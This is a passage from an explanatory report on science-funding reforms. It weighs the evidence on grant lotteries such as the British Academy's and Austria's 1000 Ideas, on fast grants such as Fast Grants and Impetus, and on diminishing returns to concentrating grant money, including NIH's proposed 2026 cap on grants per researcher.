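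*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) tests whether the lottery caused the rise in applications by comparing the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship programs, which also had data from before and after the switch. It estimates that the change brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers and a relative decline among white ones. The comparison makes a general trend a less likely explanation for the growth, but fellowships pay for a different stage or kind of work, so demand for them might have grown at a different rate even without the lottery. Emond works for the Academy.

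Applicants elsewhere generally say that a lottery doesn't affect them. In New Zealand, 69 percent said it hadn't changed their approach to the application. At Leeds, seven of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire said the lottery hadn't influenced their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off. These surveys miss anyone who didn't apply because of the lottery. The British Academy may also have attracted people who thought their odds had improved. If the number of awards stayed the same, though, 70 percent more applications would have cut the average applicant's chance by about two-fifths.

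### Whether applicants think it fair

A draw treats everyone in the band equally, whatever their name, university or subject. Many applicants accept this, though winners accept it more readily. In a survey about the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, 81 percent of award holders and 57 percent of unfunded applicants found partial randomization acceptable for that program. About half of the unfunded applicants thought it raised the risk of funding poor projects. One applicant at Leeds was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score could beat a better one, which the design does allow.

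Leeds also checked the gender, race, disability and career stage of the winning teams, and planned to repeat the draw if the result favored an already privileged group, but never had to. This well-meant rule would have let the organizers discard a valid draw because they disliked the outcome. A funder that wants a minimum number of awards for some group can reserve them before the draw, so that applicants know the rules.

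### What a lottery saves

Leeds used 14 reviewers for its lottery round, and all of them finished their reviews. The year before, it used 20, and three of them left 15 reviews incomplete. However, the university had also replaced ten scored criteria and a full panel meeting with six yes-or-no questions. This change must account for most of the reduction in reviewers' work, since the lottery itself decided only one grant.

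Applicants bear most of the cost of a grant competition. Nintil quotes one estimate that the whole system, including writing applications, costs 20 to 35 percent of the money awarded. In theory, a lottery could reduce this cost. In another model by Gross and Bergstrom, applicants compete by putting more and more work into their proposals, much of it useless for the research. If every proposal above a threshold has the same chance, applicants gain nothing by improving a proposal that is already safely above it.

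There is little sign in practice that lotteries save applicants time. In the New Zealand survey, 75 percent of applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent preparing. A lottery that attracts more applicants can also increase the total time spent on applications. With 70 percent more applications, the average one would have to take 41 percent less time to write to keep the total the same, and reviewers would have more proposals to screen. A funder that wants to save researchers' time would do better to ask for shorter applications, with or without a draw.

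### Whether lotteries fund riskier research

If reviewers mark down risky proposals, a lottery removes that penalty within the band, but it can't help risky proposals that the same reviewers have screened out. Suppose 20 of the 100 proposals in the earlier example are risky and just as good as the others, so that an unbiased funder would support four of them. Because reviewers dislike risk, only one is a clear winner, six land near the bottom of the band and 13 fail the screening. A funder that follows the ranking supports only the clear winner. A funder that uses the lottery supports 2.5 on average (1 + 6 × 0.25), which closes half the gap between one and four. Shahar Avin's simulations, discussed later, support the broader claim that lotteries protect unconventional work.

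The best real test so far is Austria's 1000 Ideas program, which offers up to €175,000 over two years for radical ideas. From 2020 to 2025 it funded 107 of 1,135 applications. Members of the fund's board screen anonymous proposals, and an international jury picks some for immediate funding and calls others "worthy of funding". The board then draws sealed letters to choose about as many winners from the second group as the jury picked. Winners never learn whether the jury or the draw chose them.

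The fund hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the program. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (2026), Vingre, Machado and colleagues compared the program's applicants with applicants for the fund's ordinary project grants. After removing average trends, they measured how widely researchers' citations varied following the funding decision. The table gives the standard deviations.

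| | Ordinary project grants | 1000 Ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funded applicants | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.52 | 2.97 |

Citations varied more among researchers funded by 1000 Ideas than among those with ordinary grants. This gap was statistically significant, but the same gap among unfunded applicants was not, so Vingre and colleagues conclude that the program itself produced the wider spread. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the gap among unfunded applicants (0.45) is about four-fifths as large as the gap among funded ones (0.55), and a nonsignificant gap isn't necessarily zero. Within 1000 Ideas, citations varied only slightly more among funded applicants than unfunded ones, although the evaluators' test, which measures spread differently, found that difference significant. The simplest explanation is that 1000 Ideas mostly attracts researchers whose citations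 vary widely whether or not they are funded. The data also cover all of a researcher's papers, and a small two-year grant pays for only some of them.

There is somewhat better evidence that the grants changed what people worked on. After the decision, winners' papers drew on a wider range of fields than losers' papers, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The estimate was similar but less certain when the evaluators compared winners with holders of ordinary grants. They found no clear effect on average citations, disruption or the novelty of the text.

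Many projects also missed their aims. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts the share at around a quarter of award holders. In the full evaluation, 21 percent of the 56 who answered the question reported a failure, such as data that didn't support a major hypothesis, but another 45 percent said their project was still running. Among those who could already say yes or no, nearly two in five reported a failure. Hypotheses fail in ordinary projects too, and nobody asked holders of ordinary grants the same question, so this rate is consistent with risky research but doesn't show that these projects were riskier than usual.

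### Why the Austrian results don't isolate the lottery

The 1000 Ideas program differs from ordinary Austrian grants in many ways besides the lottery. It hides applicants' names, offers less money for less time, and doesn't pay for doctoral students. It asks the jury for ideas that could overturn a field and tells applicants that failure is acceptable. It also flags proposals on which the first two reviewers sharply disagreed, so that a jury member can take another look. Any of these differences could attract or select riskier work. Self-selection is probably important, because 74 percent of both winners and losers said that wanting to do more unconventional research was a major reason for applying. Many of them can't have been attracted by the lottery, since 40 percent of winners and about half of the losers didn't know about it when they applied.

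Vingre and colleagues tried to isolate the lottery's effect by checking which applicants won under each method. Among applicants in the draw, they estimate that those whose past work was one standard deviation more interdisciplinary were 10.5 percentage points more likely to win, and those whose past work was one standard deviation more highly cited were 15.8 points less likely. They conclude that the lottery favors exploratory researchers.

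But a fair draw of sealed letters can't favor interdisciplinary applicants or disadvantage highly cited ones, so both true effects should be zero. The estimates probably reflect luck in a small pool, or a problem in how the data identify who was in the draw. The evaluators warn that the pool was small and call the results indicative. A draw can remove the jury's preferences among borderline proposals, but it isn't clear that this jury avoided risk. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57 percent strongly agreed that their project had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46 percent of those in the lottery and 40 percent of those it rejected. With only 30 and 39 people in the first two groups, that order could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the draw selected riskier projects than the jury did.

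The fund could isolate the lottery's effect by randomly splitting its borderline proposals into two groups, then letting the jury choose from one and drawing lots in the other. The FWF said in its reply to the evaluation that, if its budget allows, it will keep 1000 Ideas as a separate program with "the possibility of partial randomization".

### What it would take to find out

A lottery makes it much easier to measure what a grant achieves, because the winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by luck. Comparing them avoids the selection effects that trouble the Howard Hughes study. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 88 researchers who had entered New Zealand's draw, over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received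 1.06 times as many citations (95 percent interval 0.79 to 1.43).

So the grants might have cut researchers' output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The study was too small to tell, and 3.8 years is a short time to finish and publish a project. Even a precise estimate would have shown only how much winning a grant affects output, not whether the draw chose better or worse projects than a panel would have.

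Comparing a draw with a panel takes a much larger trial. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, worked through the numbers for a British program that funds trials of medical treatments. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, the number of funded projects needed in each arm is roughly

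n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

With a moderately large difference of 0.4 standard deviations, that comes to 132 projects per arm, or 264 in total. If a fifth of applications succeed, the funder needs 1,320 applications. Stafford and colleagues imagine a funder with 180 borderline applications a year, which would need 7.3 years to make the awards. Patients might not benefit for another ten years, so the funder would have its answer around year 17. Because d is squared, a difference half as large would need four times as many projects and nearly 30 years of awards.

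Other questions can be answered much sooner because they don't depend on how funded projects turn out. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call with 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, and a 10 percent success rate. It yields 300 people for a study of who applies, 400 reviews for a study of reviewers' workload, and only 10 awards for a study of results. This is why the British Academy could report on its applicants within three years but has extended its trial to 2028, partly to learn what the research produced.

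Funders can answer some questions without running a real lottery. In what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, the panel chooses as usual and the funder calculates what a draw would have done with the same proposals. Suppose early-career researchers lead 16 of 40 borderline proposals, and the panel gives them one of the ten grants. A draw would give them four on average, and would give them one or none less than 3 percent of the time. The funder would have good reason to ask why the panel chose so few of them, although the panel might have a legitimate reason. The funder could make the same comparison using ratings of how risky each proposal is. A shadow experiment can't show how a lottery would change who applies, or what the unfunded projects would have discovered.

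A funder that holds a draw could learn more from it by asking the panel to rank the borderline proposals first and then sealing the ranking. Years later, it could check whether the winners the panel had ranked highest did better than those it had ranked lowest. This would test reviewers' judgment on the proposals where a lottery replaces it, and would take little work beyond the ranking. The test would need a few hundred grants, so small funders would have to pool their results.

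## Fast grants with short applications

Lotteries have done little to reduce the time researchers spend on applications, but fast grants reduce it by making the applications much shorter. The best-known such program is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research.

### How Fast Grants worked

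Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research program and already be working on COVID-19. The form took less than 30 minutes to complete. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 within a week, according to their article *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, published by the venture capital firm a16z. The total eventually passed 6,000.

Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications. Every funded proposal had at least three reviews, but strong support from one or two reviewers could be enough to fund it. The first decisions took 48 hours and later ones took up to two weeks. The founders put the equivalent time at NIH at 200 to 600 days. Winners could change their plans as long as they kept working on COVID-19, and had to send only a one-paragraph update each month.

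Fast Grants made grants of $10,000 to $500,000, according to its *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. During 2020 it raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, or about $190,000 per grant. It funded about 4 percent of applications. The founders estimate that each reviewer worked for 20 to 40 hours, which comes to 400 to 800 hours in total, or four to eight minutes per application.

Some of the projects were clearly useful. When nasal swabs were scarce, a team at Yale showed that saliva tests could work as well, and other grants helped the United States track new variants. The founders' best guess is that the grants made some important work happen about six months sooner, but they acknowledge that Fast Grants didn't change when vaccines arrived.

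### What the winners' answers can show

The founders later surveyed their grantees. Sixty-four percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant sped it up by a few months.

These answers can't establish what the grants achieved. The grantees were replying to people who had funded them and might do so again. Even an honest scientist can't know whether another funder would have said yes a month later, and the founders concede that most grantees might have found the money eventually.

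The thousands of rejected applicants could provide better evidence. If half of those who narrowly missed a grant carried out their projects anyway within a year, then probably only about half of the narrow winners' projects depended on the grant, whatever the winners believed. The founders may still be able to make this comparison, because their software tracked application scores.

In the same survey, 78 percent of grantees said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. This answer concerns restrictions on grants and has little to do with speed. It is also easier to imagine a bolder program than to risk a laboratory's next renewal on one. Although 81 percent said their research would become more ambitious, only 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. Many may have taken "ambitious" to mean larger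 or broader rather than riskier.

### What applications cost

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites an Australian estimate that applicants bear about 85 percent of the cost of a grant competition. Writing a proposal takes about 25 to 50 days, and funders typically accept 10 to 25 percent of proposals, so researchers spend 100 to 500 days writing proposals for each funded project.

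Fast Grants received about 23 applications for each award. At half an hour per application, applicants spent less than 12 hours in total for each funded project. A 4 percent success rate would be very wasteful with ordinary proposals, but it wastes little time when the form is this short. Schweiger and colleagues describe a private computer science competition in which 1,090 applicants sought two awards worth $120,000 in total. If each application took more than $110 worth of time, the applicants' combined time was worth more than the awards.

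A long proposal may not even help the applicant. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists and found that an average proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and co-investigators 55 hours. The time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won funding. But the best applicants may write quickly, so this doesn't show that any one applicant could write less without hurting their chances.

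Writing proposals can also contribute to research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) cites a survey in which scientists estimated that 38 percent of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Myers then studied 2,640 US professors, who expected to spend an average of seven hours a week raising funds and 20 on research. After Myers adjusted for the money they expected to raise and other differences, those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research. Those who planned more teaching and administration did plan less.

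In Myers's least favorable estimate, cutting fundraising by an hour would free 12 minutes for research but lose 23 minutes of useful work on the proposal. That estimate is imprecise, and at the far end of its 95 percent interval, the cut would free about 40 minutes for research and be worthwhile. The data are also the professors' own forecasts, and a professor with an exciting idea may plan to spend more time on both research and fundraising. Myers could only partly correct for this.

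Myers uses a simple model to show when a competition is worth its cost. If n identical scientists compete for a grant worth v, the total cost of their effort is

v × (n − 1) / n

With ten applicants, the effort spent on proposals comes to 90 percent of the value of the grant. A lottery without proposals would avoid this effort, so it is better than a competition if the effort produces nothing useful. The competition is better if society gains more from an hour spent on a proposal than the scientist loses.

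The first few hours of work on a proposal, when researchers work out what they want to do, are more likely to pass this test than the hundredth hour. That favors short proposals over both long proposals and no proposal. The half hour spent on a Fast Grants application may be too little time to improve an idea, but applicants had already started their research and had less need to improve it.

### Earlier starts and interrupted funding

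The value of an early start depends on the problem. In the spring of 2020, a Covid test that was delayed by six months might have come after the worst of the crisis. For most basic research, the same delay does much less harm. If society discounts future benefits by 5 percent a year, getting the same benefits six months sooner makes them worth only about 2.5 percent more.

Waiting does more damage when a laboratory runs out of money in the meantime. Wei Yang Tham studied NIH grants that were renewed late. *Science, interrupted* (2023), from IRIS, the research institute that supplied the data, reports that the affected laboratories halved their spending over the period from three months before the delay to a year after it, and cut it by more than 90 percent in the worst month.

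*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university records to earnings and tax data. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding interruption of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 40 percent, from roughly 7.5 to 10.5 percent. About half of these people appear to have left the country permanently.

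Tham and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison, which may not fully account for laboratories whose work had recently started to go badly. Such a laboratory may both take longer to win renewal and lose staff for reasons other than the gap in funding. Still, spending fell sharply, so the gaps themselves probably did much of the harm.

Even a funder that takes a year to decide can prevent these gaps by starting its review a year before the old grant ends. A funder that decides in two weeks but gives only one-year grants may cause more interruptions, because its grantees have to find new money every year.

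### Fast grants after the pandemic

Impetus Grants brought the model to the biology of aging in 2021. In FAS's *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, Borch Jensen, who also co-founded Impetus, says he got the idea from hearing Collison describe Fast Grants. Applications take about a day, and reviewers judge an idea's potential impact without knowing who proposed it. Impetus also arranged for the journal *GeroScience* to publish its grantees' negative results, so a failed project could still yield a paper.

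Impetus Grants made 96 awards in its first round, each within three weeks. It estimates that about 26 percent of these projects would not have found money from traditional sources, far below the 64 percent in the Fast Grants survey. The pandemic may explain some of the gap, and so may the method, since Fast Grants asked its recipients while Impetus made its own estimate. If Impetus is right, about 71 of the projects would have found funding anyway, though perhaps much later.

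There is little evidence yet on results. Impetus expected its first round to lead to four clinical trials, 11 measurement tools and 10 candidate treatments. After the program had spent more than $24 million, its grantees had published more than a dozen papers, according to *Longevity Impetus Grants* by the Rosenkranz Foundation, a donor to the program. Spending has since reached $34 million (Impetus Grants' *Bold longevity research. Fast*). None of these figures comes with a comparison group. Borch Jensen thinks it highly likely that Impetus will support more breakthroughs than the same money spent traditionally, but acknowledges having no counterfactual.

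Impetus seems to reach people other funders neglect. Students and postdoctoral researchers received 21 percent of its first awards. Borch Jensen hoped to support bold ideas until they had enough data to persuade NIH to take over. We can learn much less from Fast Grants about funding ideas without preliminary data, because it excluded scientists who had ideas about COVID-19 but had not started working on it. A slow funder could also stop requiring preliminary data.

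Other programs have made small, fast grants in several fields, including AI safety. One of them, the Experiment Foundation's "Science Angels", made 250 grants over three years, according to *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024).

The Vienna Science and Technology Fund commissioned an outside evaluation of its fast COVID-19 call of March 2020. *Evaluation of WWTF COVID-19 Rapid Response Call* (Warta, Dudenbostel and Pöschko, 2023) reports that the fund went from invitation to contract in ten days. It funded 24 of 41 applications, most with about €50,000, and the projects led directly to 83 publications. The evaluators judged the impact extraordinarily high for the money, but they relied mainly on documents and interviews and did not measure what similar projects achieved without the grant. They recommended the fast procedure for future crises and the usual one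 otherwise.

### Reputation, thin checks and small sums

A funder in a hurry may rely on people it already trusts. In Vienna, the heads of universities and institutes each chose one to three projects to submit. The winners were often established researchers, and some had projects ready to start. Women led five of the 24 funded projects. Fast Grants gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution, yet a large share of its money went to the top twenty institutions. Success rates by institution would show whether its reviewers favored these places or received more good applications from them.

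Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants worked as a response to the pandemic, but argue that making the approach standard would harm transparency and equity and is unlikely to bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency. Hiding applicants' names, as Impetus does, should reduce the advantage of well-known applicants, but it doesn't help people who never hear about the program.

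A fast grant program can review applications more thoroughly than Fast Grants did. Canada's public health research funder, CIHR, ran an urgent COVID-19 competition in which four reviewers read each application, according to its *COVID-19 May 2020 Rapid Research Funding Opportunity Results*. The competition needed 926 reviewers, compared with 20 at Fast Grants. Lighter review may be reasonable for small grants, where a mistake does less damage. It would be harder to defend for a large clinical trial, where a design flaw could waste millions or harm patients.

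Small grants also depend on someone else to pay for the laboratory. Impetus lets institutions spend at most 10 percent of an award on overhead, while it says normal rates range from 30 to more than 100 percent. If a project has $100,000 in direct expenses and $50,000 in overhead, and the grant covers only $10,000 of the overhead, the university must pay the other $40,000. Borch Jensen notes that NIH still funds most of the work in the field, so new projects need a way to continue on NIH money. NIH money has become harder to get. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports 12,588 NIH grants in 2025, down from an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade.

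Some critics quoted in Fortune (2023) question whether these experiments are worth the money when governments already run similar ones. NSF's quick grants, for example, usually reach researchers in less than a month, according to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*. Others worry about a handful of technology donors steering science.

### Whether speed leads to riskier research

A quick decision doesn't by itself encourage risk-taking, and hurried reviewers may even prefer familiar people and topics. Evidence from the European Research Council is unclear on this. Schweiger and colleagues, summarizing research on the council's decisions, report that the main penalty for very risky profiles comes in the first stage, when panel members see only a brief description and a CV. Veugelers and colleagues' analysis, described earlier, found similar penalties in both stages.

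Short applications are more promising. Suppose an unusual idea has a 5 percent chance of funding. If each proposal takes 171 hours, the average in von Hippel's survey, winning one grant would take an average of 3,420 hours of writing, and most people would not bother. With a half-hour form, it would take ten hours. Short forms could bring in ideas that researchers now keep to themselves, although reviewers would still have to choose them.

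Fast Grants let one or two enthusiastic reviewers get a proposal funded, and Impetus asked about potential impact instead of what could go wrong. Both rules made risky proposals more likely to be funded, and a slow funder could adopt either. If fast grants turn out to support riskier research than other grants do, these rules and the short forms will probably explain more of the difference than the speed.

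A funder could test whether the length of the application affects how risky the proposals are by randomly giving potential applicants either a two-page form or the usual long one, keeping the money, reviewers and waiting time the same. Experts who didn't know which form each applicant had used could then rate the proposals' risk. The similar test of NSF's INSPIRE program needed only 50 summaries, so even a small funder could have an answer within one round.

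## Larger grants for fewer researchers

Fast grants are small, so a funder can spread them across many laboratories. Most grant money, however, goes to a minority of researchers. Aagaard's *Time to break concentration* reports that 20 percent of researchers in Denmark received almost 90 percent of the money that 15 large Danish funders awarded from 2004 to 2016. This can happen without anyone planning it, because funders that use similar criteria and don't check one another's awards can easily end up choosing the same people.

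### Diminishing returns and fixed costs

Whether this concentration among recipients is wasteful depends on how output grows with the size of a grant. Suppose that

output = grant^0.6

If output scales with grant size to the power of 0.6, doubling a grant raises output by only 52 percent. Two equally able researchers who split $1 million equally would together produce 1.32 times as much as one researcher with the whole sum (2 × 0.5^0.6). With an exponent of 1, splitting the money would make no difference, and with an exponent above 1, the single large grant would produce more.

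Fixed costs can reverse the result. Suppose each laboratory must spend $300,000 on a microscope before it can do any research. The large grant leaves $700,000 for research, while the small ones leave $200,000 each. Together, the two small laboratories produce 2 × (0.2/0.7)^0.6, or about 0.94, times as much as the large one. If the microscope costs $400,000, they produce 32 percent less than the large one. But if they share a microscope, they again produce 32 percent more.

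Even with diminishing returns, a funder can get more from its budget by giving some researchers more than others. Suppose one researcher would produce twice as much as another from any given grant. To maximize total output, the funder should give the better researcher about 5.7 times as much money (2^(1/0.4)). Both would then produce the same output per dollar, and moving money either way would reduce the total. So if large laboratories produce less per dollar than small ones, the funder has probably concentrated its money too much, provided fixed costs are small and the same exponent applies to everyone.

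### Two Canadian studies

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) estimated this exponent for 374 Canadian researchers in three fields. For the number of papers, it was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry, and 0.39 in ecology and evolution. Funding explained at most 28 percent of the differences between researchers on any measure of impact.

The results for citations are less clear. The exponents were 0.76, 1.14 and 0.73, none significantly different from 1, so total citations may have risen in proportion to funding.

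Fortin and Currie also estimated that the top paper of a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58 percent more citations than the top paper of a researcher with an average grant. But a funder could support two researchers with average grants for the same money. The better-funded researcher's top paper had 14 percent fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from such a pair. The number of highly cited papers was also 20 percent higher for the pairs.

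*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) studied all 12,720 university researchers in Quebec outside the arts and humanities. It compared their grants from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. The table gives the paper's exponents, where "top-cited" means the top 10 percent of papers in a specialty.

| Field | Papers, everyone | Papers, without outliers | Top-cited papers, everyone | Top-cited papers, without outliers |
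| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

In natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of 3,142 researchers nearly tripled the exponent for papers and raised the one for top-cited papers above 1. A funder can't use such an unstable estimate to decide how large its grants should be. The estimate may be unstable partly because a fifth of the researchers had no recorded grants. Zero has no logarithm, so the analysis must have replaced the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number can strongly affect the exponent.

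The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, who matter most in a debate about concentration. They received 27 to 40 times as much money as their colleagues but published only 5 to 19 times as many papers. However, Mongeon and colleagues found that most were older researchers with important administrative roles. The study divided each grant equally among the applicants, so a dean whose name helped to win a grant would be counted as receiving money that colleagues spent.

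Mongeon and colleagues also report exponents of 0.20 to 0.30 for average citations per paper. These don't show diminishing returns, because constant returns would give an exponent of zero. A laboratory that did twice as much work of the same quality would have the same average citations per paper.

### NIH laboratories and the wider literature

The best-known American figures come from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS). NIGMS (2010) counted the papers of 2,938 investigators who held at least one of its main research grants in 2006. The median number of papers rose with NIH funding up to about $700,000 a year in direct costs, then stopped rising. The average prestige of the journals, measured by impact factor, followed the same pattern. Jeremy Berg, the institute's director at the time, called the analysis preliminary and noted that it left out money from other funders.

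The number of papers varied widely between laboratories, and NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity* found that its correlation with an investigator's funding was only 0.14. Jon Lorsch, a later NIGMS director, argued that large laboratories become inefficient because one person can supervise only so many people, and because the heads of these laboratories spend more time on grant applications and administration.

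*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject, 24 of which measured how funding relates to performance. Of the 19 that examined grant size, 17 found a negative relationship, no clear relationship, or returns that flattened or diminished as grants grew. The other two found better results with more funding but didn't test for diminishing returns.

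That count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. The 17 include two posts by Berg about the same 2,938 investigators. They also include the study of stimulus-funded R01s described earlier. Those grants produced about as much per dollar as regular ones, though their median size was $1.03 million rather than $1.87 million. This suggests constant returns, unless the extra projects were weaker. Ten of the 24 studies only correlated funding with results, without adjusting for other factors.

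Estimates of where returns start to diminish also differ widely. In the NIGMS data, funding above about $250,000 to $300,000 a year brought only modest gains, according to Aagaard and colleagues. For basic research at the National Institute of Mental Health, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant.

### Whether money causes the pattern

Better researchers tend to get larger grants, which makes money look more effective than it is, so the true exponents could be even lower than these studies' estimates. But other errors make the estimates too low. Some researchers need large grants because their work is expensive. A clinical trial, for example, may cost millions and yield one important paper. Incomplete funding records also tend to push the estimated exponent towards zero.

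Comparing average output per dollar can mislead too, because a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose a large laboratory spends $400,000 a year on a mouse colony and produces one paper for every further $50,000. With $800,000 it publishes eight papers, at $100,000 each. A small laboratory publishes four papers with $250,000, at $62,500 each. An extra $100,000 would produce two more papers at the large laboratory but only one more at the small one, even though the large laboratory spends more per paper on average.

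Some studies get closer to measuring cause and effect. Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more afterwards. This compares researchers with their own earlier output, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the result. But committees may raise grants after unusually good years, and a return to normal output could then hide the benefit of the money. Aagaard and colleagues describe a study that matched the holders of 76 generously funded South African research chairs with similar researchers who had no chair. Each additional paper cost 22 times as much for the chair holders. Unmeasured differences between the groups would have to be very large to explain that gap.

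Perhaps the most useful estimate comes from Jacques Mairesse and colleagues, reported in a summary of NBER's *Advancing the Science of Science Funding Workshop*. They used detailed spending records from a small, highly selective American university and tried to correct for the fact that funding isn't random. They estimated that the number of papers rises with a researcher's total funding to the power of 0.33, so doubling the funding would produce about 26 percent more papers. The average impact factor of the journals would fall by about 7 percent. Returns diminished strongly, but the researchers found no point at which extra money reduced output. They caution that other universities may differ.

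At the same workshop, Marc Lerchenmueller reported that a multibillion-dollar change in NIH's budget had led scientists to publish 14 percent fewer papers and had reduced the novelty of their work by 9 percent. The decline was largest among top scientists, who seemed to choose safer projects when money was plentiful. The result is surprising and deserves further testing. It also concerns a change in the whole budget, which could affect competition and hiring everywhere, so it doesn't show what would happen if a funder moved money from large laboratories to small ones.

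### The case for concentration

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* sets out several arguments for concentrating money. A small share of scientists produce much of the most influential work, and past performance predicts future performance well. Giving everyone similar amounts might also discourage the best researchers. Hicks and Katz, cited by Aagaard and colleagues, argue that funding is distributed more equally than output and should be distributed less equally. But a study of Japanese researchers found that funding was more unequal than output. Past output also partly reflects past funding.

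Another argument is that a group needs a critical mass of people to work well. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) concludes from earlier studies that the threshold is about five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. If each member cost $80,000 a year, a group of six would need $480,000, more than twice what the median investigator in the NIGMS study had. The grant itself could be smaller, because universities and fellowships often pay for some members. The threshold is also uncertain, because many of the studies inferred group membership from shared papers. It is still a good reason to avoid very small grants, but it does little to justify very large laboratories.

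Holding several grants can also protect a laboratory from bad luck. If each grant has a 45 percent chance of renewal, about the average in the NIH data described earlier, a laboratory with one grant has a 55 percent chance of losing all its funding. With three grants whose renewals are independent, that chance is about 17 percent. But a funder could provide the same continuity with longer grants or easier renewal, without giving each laboratory more money per year.

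Studies of Centres of Excellence, which concentrate money in selected groups, give modest support for concentration. In Japan, such funding was associated with higher output in four of eight fields. A study of 12 Scandinavian centres, also cited by Aagaard and colleagues, found that the money helped less recognized groups more than groups that were already among the best. If that holds elsewhere, funders should look for promising groups that lack money.

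The evidence in favor of scale is stronger at the level of institutions. *Economies of Scale and Scope in Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017), from the research institute RAND, reviewed 60 studies. Larger universities and institutes were more often found to be efficient than inefficient for their size, while the evidence on laboratories and projects was sparser and mixed. One likely explanation is that small laboratories on the same campus can share equipment and specialists. A funder could therefore benefit from concentrating money at certain institutions while still dividing it among many researchers there.

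This evidence doesn't show which approach produces more breakthroughs. If one researcher in 1,000 made a major breakthrough in any four-year period, a sample of 374, like Fortin and Currie's, would have only a 31 percent chance of including at least one. Spreading money widely gives a funder more chances at breakthroughs that small laboratories can make, but it doesn't help with those that require expensive equipment, such as a particle accelerator.

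### Caps on grants per researcher

NIGMS has long scrutinized applications from well-funded laboratories more closely. In 2010 Berg showed that a few applications with percentiles better than 20 had gone unfunded, mostly because of this policy. NIH later proposed a broader limit, the Grant Support Index. *NIH Seeks Community Input on Proposal to Cap Research Grants* (Cobb, 2026) describes the index as a complex way of accounting for each researcher's awards. NIH withdrew the proposal in 2017 after researchers protested.

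The cap NIH proposed in June 2026 is simpler because it just counts the project grants that a researcher leads or co-leads at once. The table shows the estimates in NIH's *Request for Information* (2026).

| Cap | Investigators above the cap in 2025 | Money freed | New grants this could fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four grants | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 1,900 |
| Three grants | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 3,020 |
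| Two grants | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 5,230 |

Lorsch pointed out in 2015 that when one investigator gets a third R01, another may lose their only grant. If output scales with funding to the power of 0.6 and grants are equal in size, a third grant adds only 42 percent as much output as a first. Moving it to a researcher with no grant would raise total output if that person was more than 42 percent as productive as the investigator with three. The cost of setting up a new laboratory would raise that threshold.

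NIH received nearly 3,300 responses to its proposed cap. According to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), 40 percent opposed the proposal, 32 percent had mixed views and 27 percent supported it. Among opponents, a third preferred a cap of four grants and half wanted no cap. These figures describe only the people who chose to respond. FASEB, the federation of biological societies, backed a cap with conditions (Cobb, *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards*, 2026). NIH had not announced a decision when it published its summary in August. It already limits each researcher to six applications a year (WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*), but that rule doesn't limit how many awards they can hold.

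Many respondents objected that the number of grants is a poor measure of a laboratory's size. Under a cap of two, a researcher with two $1 million grants would be unaffected, while one with three $200,000 grants would have to give one up. Researchers could ask for fewer, larger grants. They could also put a colleague's name on a grant while keeping control of the work, which would be hard to prevent because NIH's proposal lets universities transfer grants to other investigators. Established scientists might become less willing to share leadership with junior colleagues if a shared grant counted fully towards both researchers' limits.

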